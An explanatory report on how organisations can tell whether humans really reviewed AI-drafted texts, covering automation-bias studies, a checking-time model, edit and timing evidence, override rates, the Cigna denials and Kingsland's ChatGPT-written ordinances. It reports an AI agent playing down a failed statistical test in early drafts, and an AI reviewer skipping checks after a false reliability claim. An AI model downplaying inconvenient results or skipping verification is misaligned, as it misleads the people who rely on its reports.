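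The developers took these shortcuts for practical reasons. The agent produced a lot of code, and they found it harder to follow than their own. Whenever they asked for a correction, they felt they had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed other parts. Ruth would have the same problem if she asked the assistant to fix one paragraph and it rewrote the whole chapter.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, like the researchers, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks. The interviews show which shortcuts experienced users admit to, but not how often those shortcuts lead them to miss mistakes.

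### Checking after acceptance

A reviewer may also accept a text first and check it afterwards. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues studied this in *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), using an early version of GitHub Copilot, which suggested code while programmers typed. Copilot's log recorded when each suggestion appeared and when the programmer accepted or rejected it. To find out what programmers did between these events, the researchers asked 21 of them to watch a recording of their own session immediately afterwards and label what they had been doing at each moment.

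Checking Copilot's suggestions took up 22.4 per cent of the average session, more than any other activity. Sometimes the programmers accepted a suggestion without fully checking it, for instance because Copilot was offering a function line by line and they wanted to see it all first. They spent an average of 3.25 seconds on these suggestions before accepting them, or 15.21 seconds including the checking afterwards. They later edited 53 per cent of these suggestions, compared with 18 per cent of those they had checked before accepting.

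Current coding agents write whole files instead of single lines, so these times are mainly of historical interest. But people can still check AI output after they accept it. If Ines accepted the 600-word summary on Monday and compared it with its sources on Tuesday, the time she accepted it would make her look more careless than she was.

### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines *automation bias* as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and to discount information that contradicts them. People may overlook signs of an error or assume that the system's judgement is better than their own, and they also like to save effort.

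*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), a study of how people edit AI-written abstracts, distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. Ruth commits an error of commission if she accepts the 40 per cent figure. She makes an error of omission if the assistant left out the cost of charging stations and she doesn't notice. According to *For the record*, a review of research on AI-drafted clinical notes, omissions may be especially hard to catch because the reader has to recognise what is absent. Comparing every figure in the bus report with its source wouldn't reveal the missing cost, because the report has no figure for it.

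Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how well people catch planted errors. They showed 2,784 people in the United States tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table had a statement above it that a certain value was correct "according to the AI", and participants had to accept or reject it. The researchers, not an AI, had written these statements, so they knew which were wrong. Everyone saw the same ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong value.

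People caught some kinds of error more often than others. They rejected 82 per cent of values with a spelling mistake, such as two confused digits, and about 77 per cent of values that were in the table but belonged to another year or category of emissions. They caught 31 per cent of the errors that they could recognise only by applying the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, although those rules were on the screen.

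Ruth's task was harder in one respect, because she would have had to find and open the study. These participants had the source in front of them and still missed about a fifth of the simplest errors. But they were ordinary online workers, and someone who knows bus fleets might do better on errors that require understanding.

Beck and colleagues also varied how much work a rejection took. Half the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected one, and they rejected fewer values as a result. They let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct values, so their overall accuracy did not fall. For a report like Ruth's, though, missing an error is usually worse than questioning a correct figure. An approval form that requires a written reason to reject a text but only one click to accept it would probably have a similar effect.

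About 1,200 of the participants had answered questions about their attitude to AI a week earlier. Those who viewed AI favourably missed more errors. Sceptics rejected more correct values but were more accurate overall. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth made no clear difference, though it may have been too small to matter. Participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether or not they judged it correctly. But people who took longer over the whole task were somewhat more accurate in a statistical model that adjusted for age, attitudes and other factors.

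Reviewers can miss mistakes even when they have been warned that the text may contain them. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), participants who evaluated AI answers missed some errors even though they knew the purpose of the experiment. Reviewers can also judge AI text too harshly. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* describes experiments in which evaluators preferred texts labelled as human-written to identical texts labelled as AI-generated. If Ruth distrusts the assistant, she may rewrite its sentences and still leave the wrong figure in them.

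Some changes to the task do reduce over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that look for security flaws, summarises earlier research on people. Explanations can make people rely on an AI even more, but they help when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. Having people decide before they see the AI's recommendation also helps. For the bus report, a link to the page with the 14 per cent figure would be more useful than a paragraph explaining the assistant's reasoning. Ruth could also write down the saving she expects before she reads the summary.

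### Evidence that review catches errors

Review can still be useful. *For the record* cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. In a simulation, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians frequently revised names, medication doses and details of tests, any of which can alter a note's clinical meaning.

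Clinicians have an advantage over Ruth because they were in the room with the patient and can compare the draft with what they remember. A reviewer who wasn't there when somebody read the sources has no such memory to check the draft against. Careful editing also takes time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in real-world trials used few AI-drafted replies to patients, edited nearly all of those before sending them, and did not consistently save time.

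An AI's output can also lead people to abandon correct judgements. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 51 people judged medical images before and after seeing an AI's answer. According to the images' original labels, the AI's answer led them to correct 184 wrong decisions and abandon 59 right ones. When the researchers used an independent standard and only the 27 unambiguous images, the numbers were 61 and 40, and the gain in accuracy shrank from 4.9 to 1.5 percentage points. Anyone measuring how well a reviewer works with an AI therefore needs a reliable record of the right answers.

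Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested human review over a whole research project. Their AI agents carried out social science studies from the research question to the draft paper, using four datasets on health and population. In 100 runs, a person had to approve the research question, the method and the finished paper. In another 100, the agents worked without human approval. Three experts assessed whether each study was feasible, whether its method could support a causal claim, and whether the text matched the results. At least one critical failure occurred in 72 per cent of the runs without human approval and 16 per cent of the runs with it.

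These figures don't isolate the effect of human review. In the version with human approval, fixed programs also prepared the data and calculated the statistics, while in the other version the AI wrote its own code for this. Zhu and colleagues therefore did 80 more runs, 20 for each combination:

| | Failures with human approval | Failures without human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed programs | 20% | 35% |
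| AI-written code | 45% | 70% |

Runs with human approval had fewer failures in both rows, but each cell had only 20 runs, so either gap could be due to chance. The results suggest that people and fixed programs both helped, perhaps by a similar amount.

The researchers counted a run as a success if the person refused to approve a flawed paper, because the flaw had gone no further. The experts found no credible method in 35 of the 100 main runs with human approval, but only 16 of the 100 count as failures. At least 19 runs with an inadequate method were therefore not counted as failures, presumably because someone stopped the paper. This definition is a reasonable way to measure whether bad papers get out. But a reviewer who rejected everything would have a failure rate of zero, so the 16 per cent doesn't show how many good papers the process produced.

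In one case, a fixed program detected a problem, but a person still had to act on it. The agents wanted to estimate how a rural health insurance scheme in China had affected inflammation by comparing rural residents with urban ones. This comparison works only if the two groups had been following similar trends before the scheme began, and the program's standard test showed that they had not. The AI played this down in its early drafts but stated it clearly in later ones, and the person in charge then refused to approve the paper. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how long the reviewers spent on each decision or what they looked at.

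### How long a check should take

Even a conscientious reviewer has to stop checking at some point. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses a model from the theory of search to work out when. The model assumes that a draft contains at most one important error, and that a reviewer who keeps looking is equally likely to find it in any given minute, as long as they haven't found it yet. If k is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

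1 − exp(−V/k)

With k = 5, a reviewer has a 63 per cent chance of finding the error within five minutes and an 86 per cent chance within ten. The second five minutes add only 23 percentage points, and each further five minutes adds less.

The best time to stop also depends on the costs. Let q be the probability that the draft contains an error, R the minutes it takes to repair an error the reviewer finds, and c the minutes it costs somebody later if the error escapes. The expected total cost of a check lasting V minutes is the checking time, plus q multiplied by the average cost of an error:

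V + q × [R × (chance of finding it) + c × (chance of missing it)]

The reviewer should stop when another minute of checking would save less than a minute of expected cost. That point comes at

V = k × ln(q × (c − R) / k)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If q × (c − R) is no greater than k, checking isn't worthwhile at all. In Lijo's example, k is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and an escaped error costs 600 minutes, or ten hours. The table applies the formula to different error rates.

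| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Chance of finding an error that is there | Drafts with an error after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

A short review can therefore be reasonable. If Ruth had good evidence that only one in a hundred of the assistant's drafts contained an error, she could justify spending less than a minute on each, although she would miss most of the errors.

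The last column shows that a better AI doesn't reduce the share of drafts with errors remaining, as long as the error rate is high enough to make checking worthwhile. It saves the reviewer time, but the reviewer responds by checking less. Making errors easier to find does reduce that share. If direct links to the sources cut k from five minutes to one, the best checking time at a 10 per cent error rate would fall from 12 minutes to about four, and errors would remain in 0.17 per cent of drafts.

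The error rate in the model applies to the whole draft. If each of the bus report's 30 figures independently had a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, about 26 per cent of such reports would contain at least one wrong figure. The best check would then take about 17 minutes, even if Ruth still found an error in five minutes on average, though she would probably need longer to find one in a 4,000-word report.

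The result also depends on whose losses the reviewer counts. Suppose a missed error takes up only an hour of the consultancy's time, because the council bears the rest of the loss. At a 10 per cent error rate, the formula then gives a checking time of zero, so the consultancy would save money by not checking, at the council's expense.

More time doesn't make up for missing knowledge. If Ruth knew so little about buses that she needed 100 minutes on average to find an error, the formula would again give zero at a 10 per cent error rate. But it would be strange for the consultancy to skip the review when it could give the job to someone who finds errors faster. If nobody has access to the source, the formula doesn't apply, because no amount of looking would reveal the mistake.

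Lijo acknowledges that the model is simplified. A real draft can contain several errors, a repair can introduce new ones, and a reviewer can mistake correct text for an error. Under other assumptions about how people search, the exact times change and the share of escaped errors is no longer constant.

### Misjudging the AI's error rate

Ruth can calculate a sensible checking time only if she knows how often the assistant is wrong. If it makes an error in 10 per cent of drafts but she believes the figure is 1 per cent, she will check each draft for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3, saving about 11.5 minutes. But she will miss errors in about 8.5 per cent of drafts instead of 0.85. When Lijo includes the harm from those errors, counted in minutes, Ruth loses 33.5 minutes per draft overall. If she instead thought the assistant was ten times worse than it was, she would lose only about seven minutes.

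A past record can justify less checking only if someone has checked the work behind it. In Lijo's example, someone would have to examine 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors to be 95 per cent confident that checking isn't worthwhile. A lack of complaints is much weaker evidence, because clients complain only about errors they notice.

Lijo tested how false trust affects AI reviewers, not people. The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, received short AI-drafted briefs with nine financial figures about three companies, and could look up the correct figures one at a time. Lijo instructed it to count each lookup as three minutes of lost time and each missed error as ten hours. On those terms, checking all nine figures saves time on average when more than 4.5 per cent of drafts contain an error.

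When told the true error rate, the reviewer almost always looked up either everything or nothing. At a rate of 2 per cent, it looked up nothing in three-quarters of the reviews, and at 10 per cent or more it checked every line. Lijo then took 40 drafts from a set in which 30 per cent contained a planted error, and told the reviewer that the rate was 3 per cent. It looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5 per cent of the briefs still contained wrong figures afterwards. When it knew the true rate, it looked something up in every review and no errors remained.

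In another 40 reviews, Lijo again gave the false rate of 3 per cent but added that such claims should be treated as unverified. In 26 of them, the reviewer called the rate unverified and then checked nothing. Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure, and all the errors it missed came from reviews in which it never looked at such a line.

The instructions partly explain this result, since 3 per cent is below the level at which they made a full check worthwhile. The result covers one AI model and one kind of task, and Lijo warns that it is not direct evidence about people. But it does show that when an organisation has one AI check another's work, a false claim about reliability can stop the checking.

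The same experiment produced an example of unnecessary review. The AI that wrote the drafts made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. In a separate test, the reviewer, which knew nothing about that record, checked every line of 20 briefs and found nothing to correct. Drafting and reviewing together cost 2.2 times as much as having the reviewer's model write the briefs alone, which also produced no errors.

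Lijo reanalyses an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a business problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5 per cent of them got the right answer. Those who had GPT-4 and some guidance on how to use it took 26.2 minutes, but only 60 per cent were right. They may have trusted the AI too much. Lijo points out that they may also have checked little because a wrong answer in an experiment has no consequences for them, and the published data can't separate the two explanations.

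### When there is more to review than time allows

Lijo's model treats each draft separately, but a reviewer's hours are limited. Suppose Ruth has ten hours a week for reviews and a proper review takes two hours, so she can handle five reports. If AI helps her colleagues write 12 reports a week, she can leave seven unread or review all 12 less thoroughly, at 50 minutes each. Either way, the consultancy may still record 12 approvals.

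*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) states the general condition that the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the time reviewers have. If it persistently does, some items will be reviewed in name only, however conscientious the reviewers are. An organisation may be slow to notice because it sees only the errors that reviewers catch.

Hiring more reviewers may only delay the point at which they can no longer keep up. Naito assumes that the total work of reviewing grows by a fixed percentage each year, while the number of reviewers grows by at most a fixed amount, so the work must eventually exceed their capacity. If the work grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling capacity delays that point by about 2.6 years. If capacity stays the same, cutting the growth rate from 30 to 15 per cent nearly doubles the time left. Naito therefore favours limiting how much material enters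 review.

This argument is theoretical, and Naito calls the condition an uncalibrated hypothesis, but some evidence supports it. According to research Naito cites, when a promotion reduced patent examiners' hours per application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. The amount of material is also rising in some fields. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in the previous month, and trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

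Better AI should reduce the time needed to check each draft. In Lijo's example, a fall in the error rate from 10 to 1 per cent cuts the best checking time from 12.3 minutes to 0.8, so the same reviewer could handle almost 15 times as many drafts. However, errors would still escape in 0.85 per cent of them, and the number of escaped errors would rise in proportion to the number of drafts. Naito adds that people are disproportionately likely to miss rare errors.

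AI reviewers could also take over part of the work. Naito objects that somebody would have to verify the AI reviewer too, and that a person who approves its verdicts unchecked is certifying work that nobody has reviewed. This objection seems too strict if the organisation regularly tests the AI reviewer on drafts with known errors. Lijo's reviewer corrected every wrong figure that its lookups exposed, so it could have been useful if somebody had made sure it did the lookups.

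Naito's argument applies mainly to patent offices, courts and scientific journals, which can't easily control how much people send them. If a consultancy produces more than Ruth has time to check, however, it can take on fewer commissions, or decide which parts of each report she must check against the sources and tell the client that nobody has checked the rest.

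## What edits and timings say about whether anyone checked

Suppose the log shows that Ruth approved the bus report without changing it. That could happen after either a substantive or a nominal review, so the auditor has to work out how much more likely it is after a nominal one.

Statisticians express this as a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. A ratio of 1 means the evidence doesn't help. The auditor multiplies the ratio by the odds she would have given before seeing the evidence. If she thought a nominal review and a substantive one equally likely, a ratio of 20 brings her to odds of 20 to 1, or about 95 per cent, that the review was nominal. If she believed only one review in 20 at the consultancy was nominal, the same ratio brings her to roughly even odds.

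### How little an unchanged draft proves

Let q be the chance that an AI draft contains an error, and d the chance that a substantive review corrects an error that is there. Assume for now that reviewers change a draft only to correct errors. A substantive review then changes the draft with probability qd and leaves it unchanged with probability 1 − qd. A nominal review always leaves it unchanged. An unchanged draft therefore favours nominal review by a ratio of

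1 / (1 − qd)

The table uses d = 0.8, close to the 82 per cent that Beck and colleagues found for the simplest errors in their greenhouse gas tables. The ratios for separate drafts multiply, so a run of unchanged drafts can be strong evidence.

| Drafts with an error (q) | Ratio from one unchanged draft | Unchanged drafts in a row needed to reach 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.32 | 11 |
| 10% | 1.09 | 36 |
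| 2% | 1.02 | 186 |
| 1% | 1.01 | 373 |

An edit history shows less about oversight as the AI gets better. At an error rate of 30 per cent, a reviewer who handles one draft a week and never changes anything will look suspicious within three months. At 2 per cent, the same reviewer would take more than three and a half years to look as suspicious. A careful reviewer of 50 drafts at this lower error rate would have a 45 per cent chance of never correcting anything.

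In practice, the auditor would probably need more drafts than this, because it can be sensible to check less when errors are rare. If d is 15 per cent, as in Lijo's example for an error rate of 1 per cent, the auditor would need nearly 2,000 unchanged drafts in a row.

For the bus report, however, the auditor knows from outside the edit history that the draft contained an error, so q is 1 and the ratio is 1 / (1 − 0.8), or 5. This one escaped error is as strong as evidence against a proper review as 100 unchanged drafts from an assistant with a 2 per cent error rate. If the auditor started from even odds, though, there is still one chance in six that Ruth did a proper review and missed the mistake. If the mistake was hard to spot, so that a good reviewer would have caught it only 30 per cent of the time, the ratio drops to 1.4.

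### Where the calculation can go wrong

The ratios multiply only if the drafts are independent and the reviewer works the same way every time. If the assistant keeps making one mistake that Ruth doesn't recognise even when she reads carefully, eleven unchanged drafts would be little more evidence than one. A reviewer who reads closely in a quiet week and skims in a busy one doesn't fit either explanation, and a long run of drafts would average her close reading with her skimming.

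The auditor also has to know q, and a wrong value can do harm. Suppose she takes an error rate of 30 per cent from a study of an older AI model, while the assistant's true rate is 2 per cent. After 11 unchanged drafts, she would calculate odds of 20 to 1 against the reviewer. The correct odds are 1.2 to 1, because a careful reviewer had an 84 per cent chance of leaving all 11 drafts unchanged. Published error rates go out of date quickly, so an auditor who relies on them will tend to be too hard on reviewers.

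The value of d depends on the reviewer's knowledge as well as their effort. If d is 31 per cent, as it was for the hardest errors in the greenhouse gas tables, and q is 30 per cent, the auditor would need 31 unchanged drafts instead of 11. So an edit history is even worse at distinguishing a reviewer who reads every word without understanding the subject from one who doesn't read at all.

Real reviewers also edit for taste. If careful and careless reviewers both do so in half of all drafts, the ratio for an unchanged draft stays the same, because its probability halves under both explanations. If only careful reviewers do so, an unchanged draft is stronger evidence of a careless reviewer, with a ratio of about 2 even at an error rate of 2 per cent. The auditor could use this only if she knew the reviewer's habits, for instance from years of reports written before the consultancy had an AI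 assistant.

### Edits that involve no checking

A change to a draft can be weak evidence that somebody checked it. Suppose again that careful and careless reviewers each edit half of all drafts for taste, and that the auditor can see that a draft changed but not why. At an error rate of 30 per cent, careful reviewers change 62 per cent of drafts and careless ones 50 per cent, so a change is only 1.24 times as likely under careful review. At an error rate of 2 per cent, it is 1.02 times as likely.

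The auditor can do better by reading the edits, since people can make many kinds of edit without knowing whether the text is true. Ruth could replace "utilise" with "use", split a long sentence and move a comma without considering whether the claims about buses are correct. Some people make edits like these to every text out of habit, and others do it to put their mark on a colleague's work. Ruth could also ask the assistant to polish the chapter, and it might change 200 words under her account without her reading any of them.

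A reviewer who knows that someone will look at the edit history can also make changes for show. Rewording the opening sentence of each section takes a couple of minutes and leaves traces throughout the document. Such edits can make a changed draft evidence of careless review. Suppose careless reviewers make them in 90 per cent of drafts, while careful reviewers, who have nothing to hide, change 51 per cent. Careless reviewers would then be almost 1.8 times as likely as careful ones to change a draft.

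Some edits are strong evidence of checking, though. If Ruth had changed "40" to "14", she would almost certainly have got the number from the study or from someone who had read it, because she couldn't have found it just by improving the wording. Deleting the figure or adding "according to the operator" would be weaker evidence, since she might have done either on a hunch. The harder an edit would be to make without checking, the better the evidence that someone checked. Even a strong edit is evidence only about the passage it changes, so correcting the maintenance saving would not show that Ruth had looked at the other 29 figures.

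A comment can also be evidence that someone checked, if it would be hard to write without opening the source. A note that a cited study's table covers only buses under five years old meets that standard, but "Looks good, thanks!" does not. Careful reviewers who find nothing wrong make no edits, so a specific comment may be the only trace of their work in the document.

### Override rates

Organisations with too many AI drafts to read every edit may instead track the *override rate*, the share of AI outputs that reviewers reject or materially change. In *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, a conceptual paper without data of its own, Ahn (2026) argues that declaring that human oversight exists doesn't prove it does. Ahn wants organisations to look at how often reviewers reject or correct outputs, why, and how long they take, but warns that a high correction rate doesn't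 necessarily mean good oversight and recommends examining individual cases as well.

The reason for this warning becomes clear when one works out what the rate consists of. Reviewers override some drafts that contain errors and some that don't. If f is the chance that a reviewer overrides a correct draft, the override rate is

qd + (1 − q)f

Very different situations can produce the same result:

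| Situation | Error rate (q) | Errors caught (d) | Correct drafts overridden (f) | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer, weak AI | 30% | 80% | 5% | 27.5% |
| Careful reviewer, good AI | 2% | 80% | 5% | 6.5% |
| Careless reviewer, weak AI | 30% | 10% | 5% | 6.5% |
| Reviewer who rejects drafts at random | Any | 6.5% | 6.5% | 6.5% |

If a consultancy's override rate falls from 27.5 to 6.5 per cent over two years, its AI may have improved or its reviewers may have stopped paying attention. Managers can't tell which from the rate alone, and those who have just bought a new AI model will be tempted to assume it improved. In the second row, about three-quarters of the overrides were of correct drafts, so a careful reviewer of a very good AI will spend much of their effort on false alarms.

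The override rate also depends on which edits count as material. Clinicians in the trials of AI-drafted replies to patients edited nearly all the drafts they sent. Their override rate was close to 100 per cent if a warmer greeting counts, but it may have been far lower if only changes to the medical advice do. Somebody would have to read the edits to find out.

Override rates are more useful for comparing reviewers who get similar work. Suppose a firm distributes drafts from one assistant at random, and a tenth of them contain an error. A careful reviewer who catches 80 per cent of errors should correct about eight drafts in 100, and has only about one chance in 4,000 of correcting none. If one reviewer corrects none while colleagues correct between five and 12, the firm has good reason to ask what that reviewer is doing. But if only 2 per cent of drafts contained an error, the same careful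 reviewer would have one chance in five of correcting none, so the firm would need several hundred drafts per reviewer before it could conclude much.

This use of the rate depends on reviewers not working towards a target. Suppose the firm requires each reviewer to override at least 5 per cent of drafts. At an error rate of 2 per cent, a careful reviewer of 100 drafts will find one or two real errors and then need three or four more overrides, which they can get by rejecting good drafts or presenting rewordings as material changes. Everyone will meet the target, and the firm will no longer be able to tell the careful reviewers from the others. If the firm requires an edit in every draft, every draft will have one whoever reviewed it, so an edit will have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1.

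Pressure to override less is probably more common, because each override delays the work and annoys whoever wanted the draft approved. A manager can discourage Ruth from overriding without setting a formal limit, just by asking why she sends back twice as many reports as her colleagues. Ahn therefore argues that organisations must not penalise reviewers for disagreeing with the AI. A firm that wants to learn from override rates would do well to keep them out of performance reviews.

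### What reading speed rules out

Timings can settle some questions that edits can't, because nobody can read a long text in a few seconds. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. At these speeds, the 4,000-word bus report would take an average reader about 17 minutes, and most adults between 13 and 23.

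Suppose Ruth approved the report 40 seconds after she first opened it. To read it all in that time, she would have had to read 6,000 words a minute, 20 times the upper end of the normal range. At average speed, she could have read about 160 words, so she could not have finished even the assistant's 600-word summary, which takes two and a half minutes. Unlike the unchanged text, the timing doesn't become weaker evidence as the AI improves.

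An edit history normally wouldn't show when Ruth first opened the document, because opening it doesn't change it, so the auditor would need a separate log of who opened the file and when. Ruth may also have read a copy Ines emailed her on Tuesday, and opened the editor on Wednesday only to approve it. The 40 seconds therefore rule out a full reading in the editor, but not an earlier reading of another copy. Before concluding that Ruth never read it, the auditor should ask her whether she had another copy, and compare that copy with the version she approved.

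A long interval is much weaker evidence than a short one. If the report was open on Ruth's screen for 20 minutes, she may have read it, answered her email or gone to lunch. Suppose careful reviewers always have a document open for at least 17 minutes, and careless ones do so three times out of ten because they forget to close the window. An interval that long would then be about 3.3 times as likely with a careful reviewer as with a careless one. Once staff learn that somebody looks at these times, careless reviewers will leave their windows open more often, and the ratio will fall towards 1. Tracking scrolling as well would make it slightly more work to fake a review, but people can scroll without reading.

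Reading is also only part of checking. If comparing a figure with its source takes three minutes, comparing all 30 figures in the bus report takes an hour and a half. An approval after 20 minutes leaves time to read the whole report, but not to check every source. The auditor can use the timing to test a specific claim by Ruth or the consultancy. If Ruth had only 20 minutes with the report, "Ruth compared every figure with the cited study" would be false, but "Ruth reviewed the report" is too vague for the timing to contradict.

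### The Cigna case

Before generative AI was in common use, timings helped to show that doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, were approving denials in name only. Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer can reject it for medical reasons. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how Cigna's doctors handled these reviews with a system called PXDX. An algorithm compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it. If they didn't match, a doctor signed the denial, usually in a batch and without opening the patient's file. According to company documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

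Even without the timings, the number of denials would have shown how little time each claim could have received. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Working day and night for all 59 days would have allowed an average of 42 seconds per claim, and 40 eight-hour working days would have allowed less than ten. An auditor who knows only how many texts a reviewer approved in a month can do the same calculation, and the reviewer can't change the result by leaving windows open to make the reviews look longer.

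The former executive who had developed the system also told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared their cases, so it evidently regarded speed as an achievement. The company called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system existed to speed up payment, and that it was incorrect to say doctors could reject claims without examining them. It declined to explain further. Its answer is hard to reconcile with an average of 1.2 seconds per claim. Two Cigna members later sued the company in California over the system, and The Hospitalist, a medical publication, cited the same average in its account of the case.

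The timings couldn't show how many of the denials were wrong. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim hasn't reviewed it, but the algorithm may still have been right. One patient, himself a physician, fought the denial of a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, but an outside reviewer then found that the test had been medically necessary. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal. ProPublica reported in a follow-up that when a US House committee asked Cigna for documents, the committee's chair noted that about 80 per cent of appealed denials in another part of Cigna's business ended in the patient's favour. Those denials were of requests for approval before treatment, and patients with a strong case are probably more likely to appeal, so the figure can't be applied to the 300,000 denials.

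Cigna's doctors made a huge number of simple yes-or-no decisions, so it was easy to calculate the average time spent on each. Someone who signs off two or three long documents a month will rarely leave such clear evidence of whether they checked them.

### Laws from a chatbot in Kingsland

Kingsland, a city of about 20,000 people in the US state of Georgia, is a more typical case for anyone judging how AI-written documents were reviewed. For Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), the reporter Steven Hsieh asked more than 120 local governments for the chatbot sessions behind their laws. Most sent little or nothing. Kingsland's city manager, Lee Spell, handed over the complete history of his ChatGPT account, 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026.

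In December 2025 Spell wanted rules for data centres, so he gave ChatGPT regulations that another Georgia county had proposed and asked it to rewrite them for Kingsland. ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute, and it wrote and edited most of the final ordinance. The city council passed the ordinance 3–0 in March 2026. Before the vote, one council member praised the work and admitted not knowing who had put it together.

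Other texts took even less effort. *Vers des municipalités pilotées à l'IA ?* (Guillaud, 2026), a French account of Hsieh's investigation, describes a session of about three minutes in October 2025 that produced an ordinance on backflow in the water system. ChatGPT wrote a first draft and offered to turn it into a fully formatted ordinance. Spell answered "yes" 40 seconds later, and also accepted its offers to write a resolution on fees and a guide for staff and customers. The city approved the package almost unchanged two weeks later, according to Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026). An anti-discrimination policy came from a single prompt and passed four days later with only the contact details changed, according to AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026).

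Spell told Hsieh that he and his staff review every ordinance and that the AI does not run the city. He added that if a text from ChatGPT meets the city's needs, the city uses it unedited.

The chats can't disprove this statement. They show when Spell asked for a text and when he got it, but someone could have reviewed it on paper, by email or in a meeting, which the chats don't record. AI Governance Institute contrasts Spell's statement with sessions of three minutes or less that produced law word for word, but those times cover only the drafting. The city had four days to read the discrimination policy, two weeks for the water package and 11 weeks for the data centre ordinance. In the 40 seconds before his "yes", Spell could have read only about 160 words, so he probably hadn't finished the draft. That is weaker evidence of a skipped review than it may seem, because he was asking for another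 version, not approving a law.

The lack of changes doesn't prove much by itself either, since Spell is right that a good text needs no editing. How much it proves depends on how often ChatGPT's drafts contained errors, which nobody has measured. The rate may have been high, because ChatGPT had to fill in local details that Spell's short prompts left out, and he used a free account with a limited choice of models. If 90 per cent of the drafts contained something that a competent reviewer would usually have corrected (d = 0.8), three unchanged texts would give odds of more than 20 to 1. If only 30 per cent did, the ratio would be 2.3.

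The errors left in the ordinances are better evidence of whether anyone checked them. One allowed large data centres in light and "heavy industrial" zones, but Kingsland's zoning code has no heavy industrial district, Raw Story reports. Anyone who compared the ordinance with the code should have noticed. The water package included a registration fee of $25 a year, which the city's water superintendent told Hsieh should have been a one-time charge. The superintendent also didn't recognise another of the fees, according to *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (Downing, 2026). The superintendent could have spotted the problems with the fees, but either didn't see the draft before the vote or missed them.

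With d at 0.8, each of these errors favours the conclusion that review of that particular text was nominal by 5 to 1. Multiplying the ratios to get 25 to 1 that all of Kingsland's reviews were nominal would be a mistake, because news reports concentrate on the texts that went wrong. A fair count would have to cover all the drafts and include the errors that staff corrected before adoption.

The city later conceded, in a public notice quoted in News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026), that the data centre ordinance needed more work, including on how it fitted the zoning rules. Spell apologised for an "unintentional procedural oversight". The council had voted without a public hearing, which Georgia law requires before zoning decisions, although Spell maintains that one may not have been necessary here. The council eventually rescinded the ordinance.

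Guillaud reports that when Hsieh asked what certain terms in another resolution referred to, Spell replied that one would have to ask GPT where they came from. That answer may be the most revealing evidence, because someone who has examined a text closely enough to judge it can usually explain its terms, or will at least have asked about them. Even if a person read every Kingsland ordinance before the vote, which is quite possible, it is much harder to believe that every one got a substantive review.

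Records of who read each draft, and what they compared it with, would be far better evidence than the chats. The AI Governance Institute advises organisations to require "at least one documented edit, comment, or sign-off entry" before they approve an AI-drafted document. Ruth's click and the new contact details in Kingsland's discrimination policy would both satisfy that rule.

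## Recording and testing the checking itself

Edits, clicks and timings are by-products of working on a document, so an auditor can conclude little from them about the review. The consultancy can get better evidence by having Ruth record what she checks and by occasionally testing whether her checks find mistakes.

### What a record of a check contains

Suppose Ruth had opened the study on maintenance costs before approving the bus report. A useful record would identify the claim, the source, what she found there and why she accepted the text:

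| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | The text as it stood on Wednesday at 2.10 pm, with its hash |
| Claim | A neighbouring city cut its maintenance costs by 40 per cent |
| Source | The cited study, page 12, table of annual costs |
| Finding | The study gives 14 per cent, and only for buses under five years old |
| Decision | Corrected and accepted, because the recommendations still hold at 14 per cent |
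| Checked by | Ruth |

The auditor can check the entry against page 12, and could prove it if Ruth had made the entry up. The auditor can't test an entry that reads only "figures checked".

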